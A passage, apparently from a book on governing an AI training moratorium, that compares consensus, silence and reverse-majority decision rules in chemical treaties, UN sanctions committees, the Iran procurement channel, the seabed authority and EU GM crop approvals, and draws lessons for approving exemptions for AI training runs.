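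Listing a chemical also has drawbacks beyond the Rotterdam Convention's modest legal duties. In 2025 several developing countries worried that private certification schemes would exclude farmers who used a listed pesticide. Observers replied that the main schemes already classified the chemicals whose listing had been blocked as hazardous. Some governments also feared that listing methyl bromide would interfere with quarantine fumigation, which the Montreal Protocol permits.

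These concerns help to explain which chemicals states object to. In 2022 the members of the Rotterdam Convention readily listed two groups of industrial chemicals that the Stockholm Convention had already restricted, but failed to agree on several pesticides in everyday use. Because listing requires consensus, a handful of objectors can block it.

Another comparison within Stockholm supports this. The treaty contains the three-quarters rule for adding chemicals, but the members have never agreed on a general voting rule for other matters and left it in brackets again in 2025. Without a vote to fall back on, they took from their first meeting in 2005 until 2023 to set up a procedure for dealing with members that break the rules, though they were adding chemicals throughout that time. Part of the delay would probably have happened anyway, because compliance is a more sensitive subject than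 most chemicals.

### Attempts to get around Rotterdam's rule

After the failures of 2015, members of the Rotterdam Convention spent several years discussing alternatives, including a voluntary list and letting states opt in or out of each listing. Some delegates thought the vote under the Stockholm Convention had made reform harder, because governments that had been willing to accept a voting rule in theory had now seen others use one.

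Members of the Rotterdam Convention can amend it by a three-quarters vote, but adding a chemical to its main list takes consensus. In 2019 they voted to adopt a compliance procedure that a few objectors had held up for years. In 2023 some members proposed a new annex for chemicals that the consensus rule had kept off the main list. Only countries that ratified the annex would have had to apply the consent procedure to those chemicals. The proposal fell narrowly short of a three-quarters majority.

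That defeat suggests many more governments value the veto than use it. Only a handful openly opposed listing most of the blocked chemicals in 2025, but over a quarter of those voting in 2023 rejected an annex that would have bypassed the veto without binding them. Some may have objected to the annex on legal grounds rather than to protect a chemical, and others may have expected to need a veto later. States negotiating a moratorium would do better to settle the voting rule before anyone knows which exemptions it will block.

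In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed a change in the other direction, under which any item that members hadn't settled after three ordinary meetings would have dropped off the agenda. Countries opposed to listing chrysotile would then no longer have had to object every two years. Because the default outcome was no listing, the seemingly neutral deadline would have made a temporary block permanent. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

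### Decisions without enough people in the room

Voting rules also fail when too few members are present to vote. On the last day of the 2025 meetings, two countries blocked eastern Europe's nominations for the three conventions' governing bodies. The region's countries had apparently voted among themselves, but Russia denied that they had agreed to hold a vote. The president of the Basel meeting ruled that she had received no nominations. When other members challenged her, Russia demanded a secret ballot and a quorum check. Too many delegates had left for a vote to be possible, so her ruling stood.

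Consensus allows the opposite mistake, in which a decision passes because members who would have objected missed something in the text. On 1 May, members of the Basel Convention adopted changes to the powers of their compliance committee, and the next day Latin American governments asked to reopen the decision. Many ministers and delegates had been at a high-level session elsewhere when the text passed, and had missed a clause on punishing countries that didn't file reports for over five years. The governments eventually got the clause rewritten. If the decision had authorised a training run, the developer could have started before it was changed.

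### The exemptions that consensus buys

Members of the Stockholm Convention usually avoid a vote by granting exemptions. In 2015 Russia opposed listing a group of chemicals called polychlorinated naphthalenes because its industry still used some of them. A week later Russia proposed banning them with an exemption for that use, and everyone accepted. India might have obtained a similar exemption if it had made its proposal earlier.

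The Stockholm Convention's history does not establish that the possibility of a vote turned outright objections into requests for exemptions. Members had already listed a flame retardant with exemptions in 2013, before anyone had called a vote. The convention had allowed votes from the beginning, so there is no earlier period without that possibility for comparison.

Governments requested many exemptions in 2025. Chlorpyrifos received exemptions for particular combinations of crops and pests, and for locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks and the foundations of buildings. Another group of chemicals, used to make plastics flexible, received many more, some lasting until 2041. Critics complained that the scientific committee had already reviewed the case for exemptions, and that governments were adding others at the meeting without the same scrutiny.

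Two further decisions loosened existing bans. South Korea received four more years to use certain chemicals in fire-fighting foam, although many governments had reservations. Ethiopia asked for a new exemption for UV-328, a plastic additive, in aircraft seals and adhesives. Members of the Stockholm Convention had never before reopened a listing to add an exemption, but they agreed to this one, and many insisted that it must not become a precedent.

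The three-quarters rule did not protect the sceptical states here because nobody called a vote. They could have objected, but each probably had an exemption of its own to defend or thought it might request one later. Under an AI moratorium, a state could similarly request an exemption for a new training run in the closing session of a meeting and offer to support another state's request in return. If the council could only consider applications that its technical staff had reviewed, each request would at least get some scrutiny before a decision.

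## Approval unless one state objects: UN committees on Iraq and Iran

Members of the Stockholm Convention let doubtful exemptions through because nobody at the meeting objected. Under a no-objection procedure, a proposal also passes if nobody objects, but members receive it in writing and have until a deadline to object.

The UN General Assembly adopted a simple version of the silence procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates out of its headquarters. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the Assembly's president sent each draft to all member states and gave them at least 72 hours to object by email. If one did, the president told the others that the silence was broken, and could return the draft to its sponsors with the objection or name a facilitator for further talks. A revised draft had to go through the procedure again. If nobody objected,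 the president confirmed by letter that the Assembly had adopted the draft.

The Assembly can normally outvote an objector, but it had no technical means of voting under this procedure, so each of its 193 members temporarily had a veto. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a similar procedure a week later, but had members of its bureau consult their regional groups before its president circulated a draft, so that governments with doubts could raise them before the silence period began.

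Committees that review technical files often also need ways to gain time. An extension sets a new deadline, and the proposal still passes if nobody objects by then. A hold suspends the deadline.

### When silence counts as consent

In general international law, a state's silence has no legal meaning by itself. *State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026), a talk to government legal advisers, set out when courts may treat it as acceptance. Another state must have made a clear and consistent claim that affects the silent state's rights and calls for a reaction. The silent state must have known about the claim, or been in a position where it should have known. It must also have had a reasonable time to react and not been prevented from doing so.

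States that join a no-objection procedure agree in advance that silence at the deadline means approval. Azaria was mainly discussing whether silence can change the law on the use of force, so her conditions don't decide whether an exemption is valid, but they are still a good test of whether the silent states agreed to anything. "To what are they saying yes?" she asks about silence in the face of inconsistent claims. Forty governments that stay silent on an application for one antibiotics model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP have accepted something definite, but if the application covers "medical models", each may have imagined a different set of training runs.

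The condition about knowledge is harder to meet. When a state writes to the Security Council to justify using force, Azaria would presume that the Council's members know of the letter once it is online. She would not presume that other states know of it until the UN has published it in its record of the Council's practice. By the same reasoning, a government that received only a two-page summary of an application for an AI training exemption does not accept the attachments by staying silent.

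Governments also stay silent for reasons other than agreement. In an anonymous survey of legal advisers, Azaria's research group listed eleven non-legal reasons for silence, and respondents had come across all of them. Courts have rarely accepted such explanations, including the wish to stay on good terms with a neighbour. A state that let a dangerous exemption pass to avoid a quarrel could therefore find it hard to argue later that it had never consented.

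### Fifteen members, two readers

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned most trade with Iraq and set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions. From 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme allowed Iraq to sell oil and spend part of the money, which the UN held in a separate account, on civilian goods. The main source on how the sanctions committee worked is *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), by the Independent Inquiry Committee, which was chaired by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. According to the report, Iraq sold over $64 billion of oil through the programme, and about $34.5 billion of this paid for goods for central and southern Iraq.

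A supplier applied through its own government. UN staff checked the price and the paperwork, then sent the application to the committee. Members had two days to object to contracts for food and medicine, and seven days for other goods. Any member could block a contract or place it on hold.

Officials estimated that the United States placed about 90% of the holds and the United Kingdom about 10%. Other members rarely placed any, and officials from the Netherlands, Norway and Syria said their countries never had. Jean-David Levitte, France's former ambassador to the UN, wrote that only the United States and the United Kingdom received the complete contracts, because only they had asked for them. Most of the other thirteen governments therefore raised no objection to contracts they had not seen in full. Germany and Japan, however, reviewed applications closely when they sat on the committee.

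As in CoCom, one government did most of the reviewing. The United States needed more than the seven days the rules allowed because it sent each application to the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. American officials said they placed some holds only because they needed more time to read the documents. A short deadline may therefore not speed up decisions if members can pause it.

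### What the holds caught

UN News' *Iraq* describes the committee's work in the week to 11 May, probably in 2001. The committee released 24 contracts and put another 24 on hold, so the number on hold didn't change. But the released contracts were worth $42 million and the newly held ones $238 million, including one electricity contract worth $147 million. The new holds covered locomotives, radio transmitters, water pumps, generators and laboratory equipment. They raised the total value on hold to about $3.7 billion. Members often objected that the file lacked technical specifications or that the goods could have a military use.

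By late June 2002 the committee had 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion on hold, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). Members seldom had to defend an outright refusal. In 2002 they placed 806 applications for humanitarian goods on hold and refused 30.

Some members suspected political motives behind the holds. A Dutch official told the inquiry that the United States wanted regime change and exaggerated the military uses of ordinary goods. A Portuguese official found the holds restrictive but not malicious, and pointed out that only the Americans and the British had the staff to screen the contracts. American officials admitted that they defined military use more broadly than others did.

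Under the same procedure, the committee blocked far more applications to send goods to Iraq outside the programme. It received 8,898 of these in 2002, approved 3,847 (43%), put 831 on hold and blocked 4,218 (47%). The UN Security Council report gives no reasons for the blocks. The applications had a stated value of over $41 billion, nearly four times what Iraq earned from oil under the programme that year, so many may have been speculative offers. Still, a no-objection procedure can be as strict as consensus when a powerful member reads the files and is willing to object.

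### The 2002 reform

The Council had already reduced the committee's workload in December 1999, when it let UN staff approve food, medicine and other goods on a "green list" without asking the members. Resolution 1409, which the Council adopted unanimously on 14 May 2002, instead listed goods with possible military uses and sent only those to the committee. UN weapons inspectors and experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency compared each application with the list, and if they found no listed goods, the sale could go ahead.

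*Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (United Nations, 2002) gives the full procedure, which set a time limit and a default for almost every stage.

| Stage | Time allowed | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts compare the goods with the list | 10 working days | The application is approved |
| Supplier's side answers a request for information | 90 days, then another 90 | The application lapses |
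| Committee decides on listed goods | 10 working days, or 20 after it receives extra information | The goods are approved |
| Supplier's government contests the committee's refusal | 30 working days | The refusal stands |

Suppliers now benefited if the reviewers were late, but their applications ended if they were late themselves. A member could still ask for more information, but the time limit started running again once the answer arrived. The committee had to explain any refusal. Unlisted goods could go ahead even if the same contract included listed ones. The committee kept its existing way of deciding on listed goods, so one objection could presumably still stop a sale.

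Syria voted for the resolution but complained that its proposals for ending the political blocking of contracts had made no progress. The reform at least made it possible to test whether the blocking was political, because technical experts with no vote on the committee now reviewed the old holds.

UN staff first sorted the backlog. They returned contracts containing goods on earlier control lists to the governments that had submitted them, which could apply again, and sent the rest to the experts. UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* reports that the first 14 contracts were cleared in July 2002. By the end of the year the experts had reassessed 1,860 contracts.

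| Reassessed holds at the end of 2002 | Applications | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No listed goods, so approved | 969 (52%) | Over $1.6 billion |
| Experts still had questions | 753 (40%) | Almost $2.6 billion |
| Others | 138 (7%) | About $0.5 billion |

More than half of these holds blocked goods that the Council's list didn't treat as dangerous, including medicines and water-treatment equipment. That supports the critics, but it doesn't show that the United States acted in bad faith, because the list was a compromise and the holds dated from before it applied. The experts' questions about another 753 contracts also suggest that many files lacked technical details, as the Americans and the British had complained.

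The Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN department that handled the contracts, predicted that the reform would eliminate holds within months. The formal category of holds did disappear, but $2.6 billion of contracts were still waiting under a different name at the end of the year. Any of these contracts would lapse if its supplier failed to answer, which would shrink the backlog without anyone deciding whether the goods were safe.

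The reform also let the committee concentrate on fewer cases. Between July and December 2002 the UN processed 4,563 applications, and the experts found listed goods in 193 of them. By the end of the year the committee had finished with 74 of these, refusing 53 (72%).

Approval of the other 96% depended entirely on the experts and the list. The UN was processing about 35 applications every working day, and an application was approved if the experts didn't respond within ten days. The annual report doesn't record how many applications were approved this way, so outsiders can't tell how often the experts had looked at the goods. The book's AI treaty has the same weakness in its 30-day rule for smaller training runs.

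The list went unchanged for seven months. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* then added items such as satellite-navigation jammers and fast boats, and set quantity limits for some medicines. Iraq could still buy the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, but orders above normal civilian use would need review. The experts had to record cases where the list was ambiguous or an order seemed larger than civilians would need, and the Council would use these records when it next revised the list.

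An AI moratorium could use a similar list to clear most exemptions quickly. The list might cover training data on toxins and viruses, or plans to train a model to write software exploits. A pump's flow rate doesn't change after the sale, but nobody knows all of a model's capabilities before training. A model could turn out to be dangerous even if experts found nothing on the list in the application. They would therefore also have to check test results against the list during training.

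### The warnings about prices

While the United States and Britain were looking for military goods in the contracts, Iraq was using the same contracts to raise money by asking suppliers for kickbacks, typically of about 10%. A supplier raised its price, was paid from the UN account, and secretly passed the difference to the Iraqi government.

UN customs experts checked prices, and in 2001 and 2002 they warned the committee that at least 70 contracts seemed overpriced. They noted that some school desks cost about 50% more than in earlier applications and some computers cost about twice the market price. The Independent Inquiry Committee later established that Iraq had demanded kickbacks on at least 45 of these contracts, worth about $9.2 million.

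Only one of the 70 contracts seems to have drawn an objection over price. The United States and Britain both put a contract for CD-ROMs on hold because of its charges for delivery and after-sales service. The United States placed holds on 33 of the 70, but 32 of those were for other reasons. UN staff, not the committee, approved at least 28 of the contracts under their authority to clear harmless goods.

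The committee therefore blocked one kind of risk and let another through, even though the same two governments were reading the same files. In partial defence, an American official said that overpriced contracts almost always raised military concerns too, and that officials cited those instead. That could explain some of the 32 holds, but not why so few members asked about prices or why none asked the UN staff for a more thorough check.

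This happened partly because each group relied on the other. Several governments told the inquiry that checking prices was the UN staff's job. The staff believed they had no authority to stop a contract over its price. They therefore forwarded their warnings and the suppliers' explanations without assessing them, even when one supplier attributed its high price partly to "better negotiation with the client".

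Objecting also had drawbacks for the state that did it, as volunteering does in the volunteer's dilemma. Other members were already attacking Britain for its holds on possible military goods, and British officials thought it politically impossible to maintain a hold based on price alone without the UN staff's support. They also had to consider that a hold would delay food or medicine.

The committee also couldn't easily investigate the kickbacks, because an investigation required consensus. The United States and Britain asked for a briefing in early 2001, but the UN staff supplied no details. Russia maintained that there was no credible evidence to justify an inquiry. A single state could therefore keep the committee from learning which contracts to stop, even though any member had the power to stop one.

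Approving the overpriced contracts may have been a reasonable choice. Iraqis still received the school desks, and Iraq earned far more by smuggling oil outside the programme than from kickbacks, so holds over price would have cut only part of its illicit income. But the Independent Inquiry Committee pointed out that the kickbacks could have paid for smuggled weapons more dangerous than the goods on hold.

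The customs experts had also missed most of the overpricing. In 2003 American defence auditors examined 759 approved contracts and found potential overpricing in at least 48% of them, totalling $656 million.

Reviewers of the antibiotics model could make the same mistake. They might study the biological data closely out of worry about toxins, while nobody checked whether the institute's estimate of the computation was plausible or who would control the finished model. If no one objected by the deadline, their silence would look the same as if they had checked everything. To prevent this, the rules could name a reviewer for each risk and start the objection period only after every reviewer has reported.

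Expert warnings could also switch the default from approval to rejection. In the Iraq committee, a contract with a warning attached still passed if no member objected. If such contracts had needed active approval, members would have had to take responsibility for letting them through.

### The channel for nuclear sales to Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and created a "procurement channel" for nuclear-related sales to Iran. Each sale needed advance approval, case by case, according to the Council's facilitator for the resolution (UN Security Council, 2016).

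A government that wanted to permit a sale sent a proposal to the Council, and the deal's members reviewed it in a Procurement Working Group, which an EU official coordinated. One member's disapproval normally prevented the group from recommending approval. If the group recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

The second stage gave very little protection, so any real scrutiny had to happen in the working group. The Council could reject a sale only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so China alone could have vetoed the rejection of a Chinese sale. The other ten members could stop a sale only with the cooperation of the five permanent members, all of which had already reviewed it in the working group.

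The channel handled very few cases. By June 2017, it had received 16 proposals since opening in January 2016. The Council had approved 10, governments had withdrawn two, and four were under review (United Nations, 2017). Another eight arrived in the following months, according to the next United Nations report. The working group's reports, beginning with UN Security Council (2017) and UN Security Council (2018), give more detail about several periods.

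| Period | New proposals | Recommended for approval | Recommended for refusal | Withdrawn | Under review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2017 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mid-2018 report | 13 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Apparently the next report | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second half of 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half of 2020 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some decisions concern proposals from the period before. Over these five periods, the group recommended 20 approvals and one refusal, and governments withdrew six proposals. Withdrawals were therefore a better sign of resistance than refusals, as in CoCom. But the group kept proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a government withdrew because another member objected or because the buyer changed its mind.

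The reports don't include processing times. Some cases carried over from one half-year to the next, including one under review in June 2019 that received its recommendation later that year. Without filing and decision dates, nobody outside the group can tell whether a long review was careful or had stalled.

### How the Iran channel emptied and ended

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. The other members kept the channel open, but the number of proposals fell. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2019) records no new proposals in the second half of that year. Its successor, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2020), lists three, all from one country. United Nations (2022) again shows none for the second half of 2022. According to the UN Security Council's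 *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025), the working group held its 95th to 99th meetings in the six months to May 2025 and had nothing to review.

The American withdrawal removed a member that could object, which should have made approval easier. American sanctions probably mattered more, since a company with business in the United States had good reason to avoid Iran even with the UN's permission. A permit for an AI training run could likewise be useless if the chips came from a country that refused to honour it. Some companies may also not have understood the channel. Even before the withdrawal, UN staff had found a general lack of understanding of the resolution, especially in the private sector.

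Governments continued to notify the Council of activities that required notice but not approval. The Council received eight such notices in the second half of 2022 and six in the second half of 2025.

The channel ended in a dispute over a different default rule, which diplomats called "snapback". Resolution 2231 had lifted earlier UN sanctions on Iran, but a member of the deal could bring them back by notifying the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

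A single supplier could keep the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India in force against the wishes of all the others. Snapback under Resolution 2231 solved this problem by letting any dissatisfied member end the arrangement, however much the others were earning from it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025. After Iran stopped implementing its nuclear commitments in February 2021, the IAEA verified that it had enriched uranium to as much as 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%, and had built up a stockpile nearly 50 times the limit. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records that the 30 days ended on 27 September without a Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

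China, Iran and Russia refused to accept the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and so had no right to use the procedure, which made their notice void. They also said that all of Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, its scheduled termination date. The Europeans replied that they had followed the procedure exactly and that six earlier sanctions resolutions were back in force.

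On either view, the procurement channel no longer exists. The European governments consider the old UN sanctions on Iran binding again. China and Russia consider that the Council's restrictions have ended, so in their view a company no longer needs the Council's permission to sell nuclear equipment to Iran.

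## Approval unless states vote to reject: seabed mining, the Al-Qaida list and EU crop authorisations

Once the working group on Iran had recommended a nuclear sale, the Security Council could stop it only by voting to reject it. Three other bodies put a similar burden on opponents. The International Seabed Authority decides who may explore the deep seabed for minerals, a UN committee decides who stays on the Al-Qaida sanctions list, and the EU decides which genetically modified (GM) crops companies may grow or sell. In each, specialists report first, and one state's objection can't by itself defeat an approval the specialists favour.

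### How the Seabed Authority's rule works

The International Seabed Authority controls mineral activities on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which covers about 54% of the world's oceans, according to a Q&A it published. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a member state to sponsor it, and submits a "plan of work". The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to a Council of 36 states, which then decides.

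Under the treaty text published by the International Seabed Authority (2025), a favourable recommendation is very hard to overturn. The Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed activities, and major exporters of the same minerals from land. The fourth contains the developing states that hold the remaining seats. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved.

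With all 36 members voting, a rejection needs 24 votes. It also needs three of the four votes in each four-member chamber, so two large investors can block the rejection of a plan that the other 34 members oppose. If the other investors abstain, one investor can block it alone.

In the formal model used earlier, each state's experts oppose an unsafe application with probability 0.7. If the 36 members judged independently, there would be a 74% chance that at least 24 would vote to reject an unsafe plan. The chambers reduce this to about 25%, because rejection also requires three votes from each of the three small chambers, and each chamber has only a 65% chance of reaching three. If a moratorium gave such a chamber to the six states with large AI industries, the governments most likely to sponsor applications could prevent any rejection.

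If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but it must first seek consensus and, failing that, needs a two-thirds majority that no chamber opposes. That majority is 24 votes if every member votes, whereas 13 votes are always enough to approve a plan after a favourable recommendation. The Commission normally works by consensus but can vote by simple majority, so one expert's vote could determine whether the plan's supporters or its opponents need 24 states.

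Greenpeace International (2023) reported that many delegations supported letting the Council tell the Commission to make no recommendation. States that wanted mining would then have needed a majority for it. The treaty requires the Commission to submit "appropriate recommendations", which an applicant could cite against such an instruction, but it also lets the Council give the Commission directives and provides for cases in which the Commission makes no recommendation.

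The original 1982 rule favoured applicants even more. A recommended plan passed after 14 days unless a Council member alleged in writing that it broke a specific requirement. An objection led to conciliation, and if the objector persisted, the plan passed anyway unless the Council rejected it by consensus. The applicant's sponsoring government was excluded from that consensus, so it could not block a rejection itself, but any ally on the Council could. The 1994 agreement replaced this reverse consensus with the present reverse majority.

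### Approvals without a vote

The International Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Its Council is not known to have refused any application. In 2014 the Council approved all seven plans before it, according to a report by the Authority. One application, from Impossible Metals Bahrain, was still pending in 2026. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* notes that the Council approved no new exploration contracts at its March session.

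An approval can need very little active support, as the case of Blue Minerals Jamaica shows. According to DSM Observer's *ISA Council approves Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited's plan of work for exploration* (2020), the company applied on 4 June 2020, the Commission reviewed the application in July, and the Council approved it on 10 December. The pandemic had stopped both bodies from meeting in person. The Commission adopted its recommendation by a silence procedure, and a statement by the Council's president, published by Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, indicates that the Council approved the plan in the same way.

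From 2020 to 2022 the Commission adopted 22 reports and recommendations by silence, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Decision making by consensus and the use of 'silence procedure'* (2023). Eight concerned contracts, namely the Blue Minerals plan and seven extensions. Members received each draft at least two days before a meeting and discussed it in full. When nobody had further comments, the secretary emailed the final text, which passed unless a member objected with reasons within 72 hours.

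Only one member ever broke the silence, in July 2020, when it asked for more work on a guideline for environmental impact statements. The Commission adopted a revised version the following April. The Commission's members had a much better chance of knowing what they were accepting than those of the Iraq sanctions committee, where most governments had not seen the full contracts.

In 2022 the Council asked the Commission to clarify its use of the silence procedure. The secretariat answered that the procedure only confirmed a consensus formed in discussion, and that it was useful because some members couldn't attend every meeting in full. But 72 hours may be too short for those members. All seven recommendations on extensions had the same deadline, 9 a.m. on 3 May 2021, so anyone who had missed the discussion had three days to check seven files. The Council considered all seven extensions at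 one meeting in December 2021, according to Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The treaty allows these defaults to operate one after the other, so if the Commission recommends a plan by silence and the Council then fails to decide within 60 days, the plan passes without any votes in its favour.

Campaigners have long accused the Authority of being too accommodating to miners. In 2019 Greenpeace argued that it should not set the rules for seabed mining, and the Authority rejected the criticism, according to Mining Weekly's *UN deep sea mining body rejects Greenpeace criticism*. Under the rules for extensions adopted by the International Seabed Authority (2015), the Commission can demand more data and give a contractor 45 days to amend a deficient application. If it still intends not to recommend approval, the contractor gets another 30 days to respond. This procedure is a partial defence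 of the Authority, because weak applications may be improved or withdrawn before the Council sees them, as they were in CoCom. The Authority's published decisions don't show how often this happens.

The Council has also decided only on exploration so far, which does much less damage than mining, so its record is weak evidence of how it would treat an application to mine. Refusing one could be legally risky, because the company might already have spent years exploring. Lily and Singh (2024) examine whether such a company could sue on the grounds that it had a "legitimate expectation" of being allowed to mine.

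### The 2026 extension for Nauru Ocean Resources

The rule faced its most contentious test in July 2026. Nauru (now Naoero) sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In March 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine the international seabed under US law. The United States is not a party to the seabed treaty, and the Authority's secretary-general called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. The Commission opened an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and NORI challenged the procedure before an international tribunal.

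NORI's 15-year exploration contract was due to end on 22 July 2026. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026), the Commission must recommend an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to comply but couldn't finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions don't yet justify mining. The Commission found that NORI had acted in good faith and, on 10 July, recommended a five-year extension. It had asked for more information and wanted NORI's work programme adjusted to address the issues raised.

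The reverse majority also applies to contract extensions. The Council approved NORI's extension on 20 July, ten days after the recommendation and two days before the contract would have expired (International Seabed Authority, 2026). It also extended a German and a Chinese contract.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes considerable unease. France, Germany, Spain and others said the approval must not prejudge the inquiry. Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's compliance record to count in extension decisions. Greenpeace questioned NORI's good faith, because data collected under its contract had informed the American applications. In a separate statement, Greenpeace pointed out that the tribunal had ordered only that the inquiry and the extension proceed separately with due process, not that the extension be granted. Nauru replied that the Commission's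 endorsement kept such decisions tied to established rules instead of ongoing negotiations.

By the end of the session, 46 countries, about a quarter of the Authority's members, supported a moratorium or pause on seabed mining, but not all of them sit on the Council. The Council has 36 members, of whom 33 attended. If all 33 had voted, a rejection would have needed 22 votes and a majority among the large investors. Sceptical governments may have settled for statements because they expected to lose a vote. They may also have thought that NORI met a fairly narrow test, whatever they felt about its parent company.

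The Council again failed to finish its rules for commercial mining, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Council must adopt those rules by consensus, but it can approve a recommended mine without consensus. Under the 1994 agreement, if a state whose company wants to mine asks for the rules, the Council has two years to complete them. If it misses that deadline, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application without them. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) interprets this as a duty only to consider the application.

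On the literal reading, a government that blocks the rules to prevent mining could help a mine start under vaguer standards. The same could happen under a moratorium if states needed consensus to agree on safety tests but could approve individual training runs without it.

### The Ombudsperson and the Al-Qaida list

A committee of all fifteen Security Council members keeps a list of people and organisations linked to Al-Qaida, and every state must freeze their assets. Removing a name resembles an exemption because it lifts a general restriction for one applicant. Until 2011 removal required consensus, so any member could block it indefinitely.

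In 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to investigate petitions. Since resolution 1989 of June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. A member that disagrees with the removal can ask for the case to go to the Security Council itself, where the permanent members can use their vetoes. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it normally stays.

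Reports by the UN Security Council (2016, 2021, 2024) give running totals, so subtracting earlier totals from later ones yields the results for each period.

| Fully processed cases | Decided | Removal granted | Removal refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 12 | 81% |
| From then to the 2021 report | 26 | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| From then to the later 2024 report | 14 | 6 | 8 | 43% |
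| Total | 102 | 71 | 31 | 70% |

The 71 successful petitions removed 66 individuals and 28 organisations. In four other cases the committee removed a person before the Ombudsperson had finished, and one petitioner withdrew after the report was complete.

No case is known in which the committee or the Council overruled a recommendation to remove a name. This shows very little about whether the recommendations were right, because all fifteen committee members must agree to stop a removal. In the formal model, if each member opposed an unsound removal with probability 0.7, all fifteen would oppose it only 0.5% of the time (0.7¹⁵). Referral to the Council is a more realistic check, because a single government can request it.

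The falling success rate therefore mostly reflects the Ombudsperson's own conclusions. Governments had listed many of the early petitioners hurriedly after the attacks of September 2001, while some later petitioners had links to Islamic State, which the list has formally covered since 2015. All 28 organisations had left the list by July 2016, which also suggests that the mix of cases changed. Changes of Ombudsperson may have mattered too.

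Each stage of the procedure has a time limit. The Ombudsperson normally has four months to gather information and two for dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend either period by two months. Including the final 60 days, a successful petition usually takes at least eight months.

It is difficult to say how many more names came off the list because of the new rule. Before the Ombudsperson, petitioners could apply through a "focal point", a UN office that passed requests to governments without assessing them. United Nations (2024) records 25 such requests concerning the old Al-Qaida and Taliban list, but it counts requests in one column and people in another, so its figures can't be used to calculate a success rate to compare with the 70%.

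Some of the later removals would probably have happened under consensus too, because other things changed at about the same time. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down European sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, because he had no effective way to challenge them. Governments then had reason to fear that their courts would stop enforcing the list. The committee reviewed every name between 2008 and 2010, and in 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list.

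Under consensus, a government with secret evidence could object without explaining why. Under the new rule, it has to either share enough of that evidence with the Ombudsperson to be persuasive or take the dispute to the Council.

### When EU governments can't decide on GM crops

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first assesses any GM crop that a company wants to sell or grow in the EU. If it finds no risk to health or the environment, the European Commission drafts an authorisation and sends it to a committee of the member states (EUbusiness). The draft passes with a qualified majority, which is 55% of the states representing at least 65% of the EU's population (LSE, *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, 2017). Rejecting it takes the same majority. If neither side reaches that majority, the result counts as "no opinion", and the draft can go to an appeal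 committee of more senior representatives. If they can't decide either, the Commission decides.

EU governments were divided from the beginning. In an early vote on importing Bt-11 maize, six states were in favour, six were against and three abstained, according to Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation*. A 2015 Commission review, reproduced by EU Monitor, found that the states had never reached a qualified majority for or against an authorisation since the EU's 2003 regulation on GM food and feed took effect. Every vote in both committees had ended in "no opinion".

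Later votes also ended without a decision. The appeal committee could not decide whether to allow three types of GM maize to be grown, according to Greens/EFA's *GMOs fail to secure support of Member States*. In March 2019 the first committee failed to decide on a soybean and a maize, as Agence Europe's *Due to a lack of sufficient majority, experts of Twenty-Eight were unable* reported.

The result can be "no opinion" even when most states are opposed. In the appeal committee, 12 states voted for authorising GHB119 cotton, 15 voted against and one abstained, according to the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. Rejection would have required votes against from at least 16 of the 28 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

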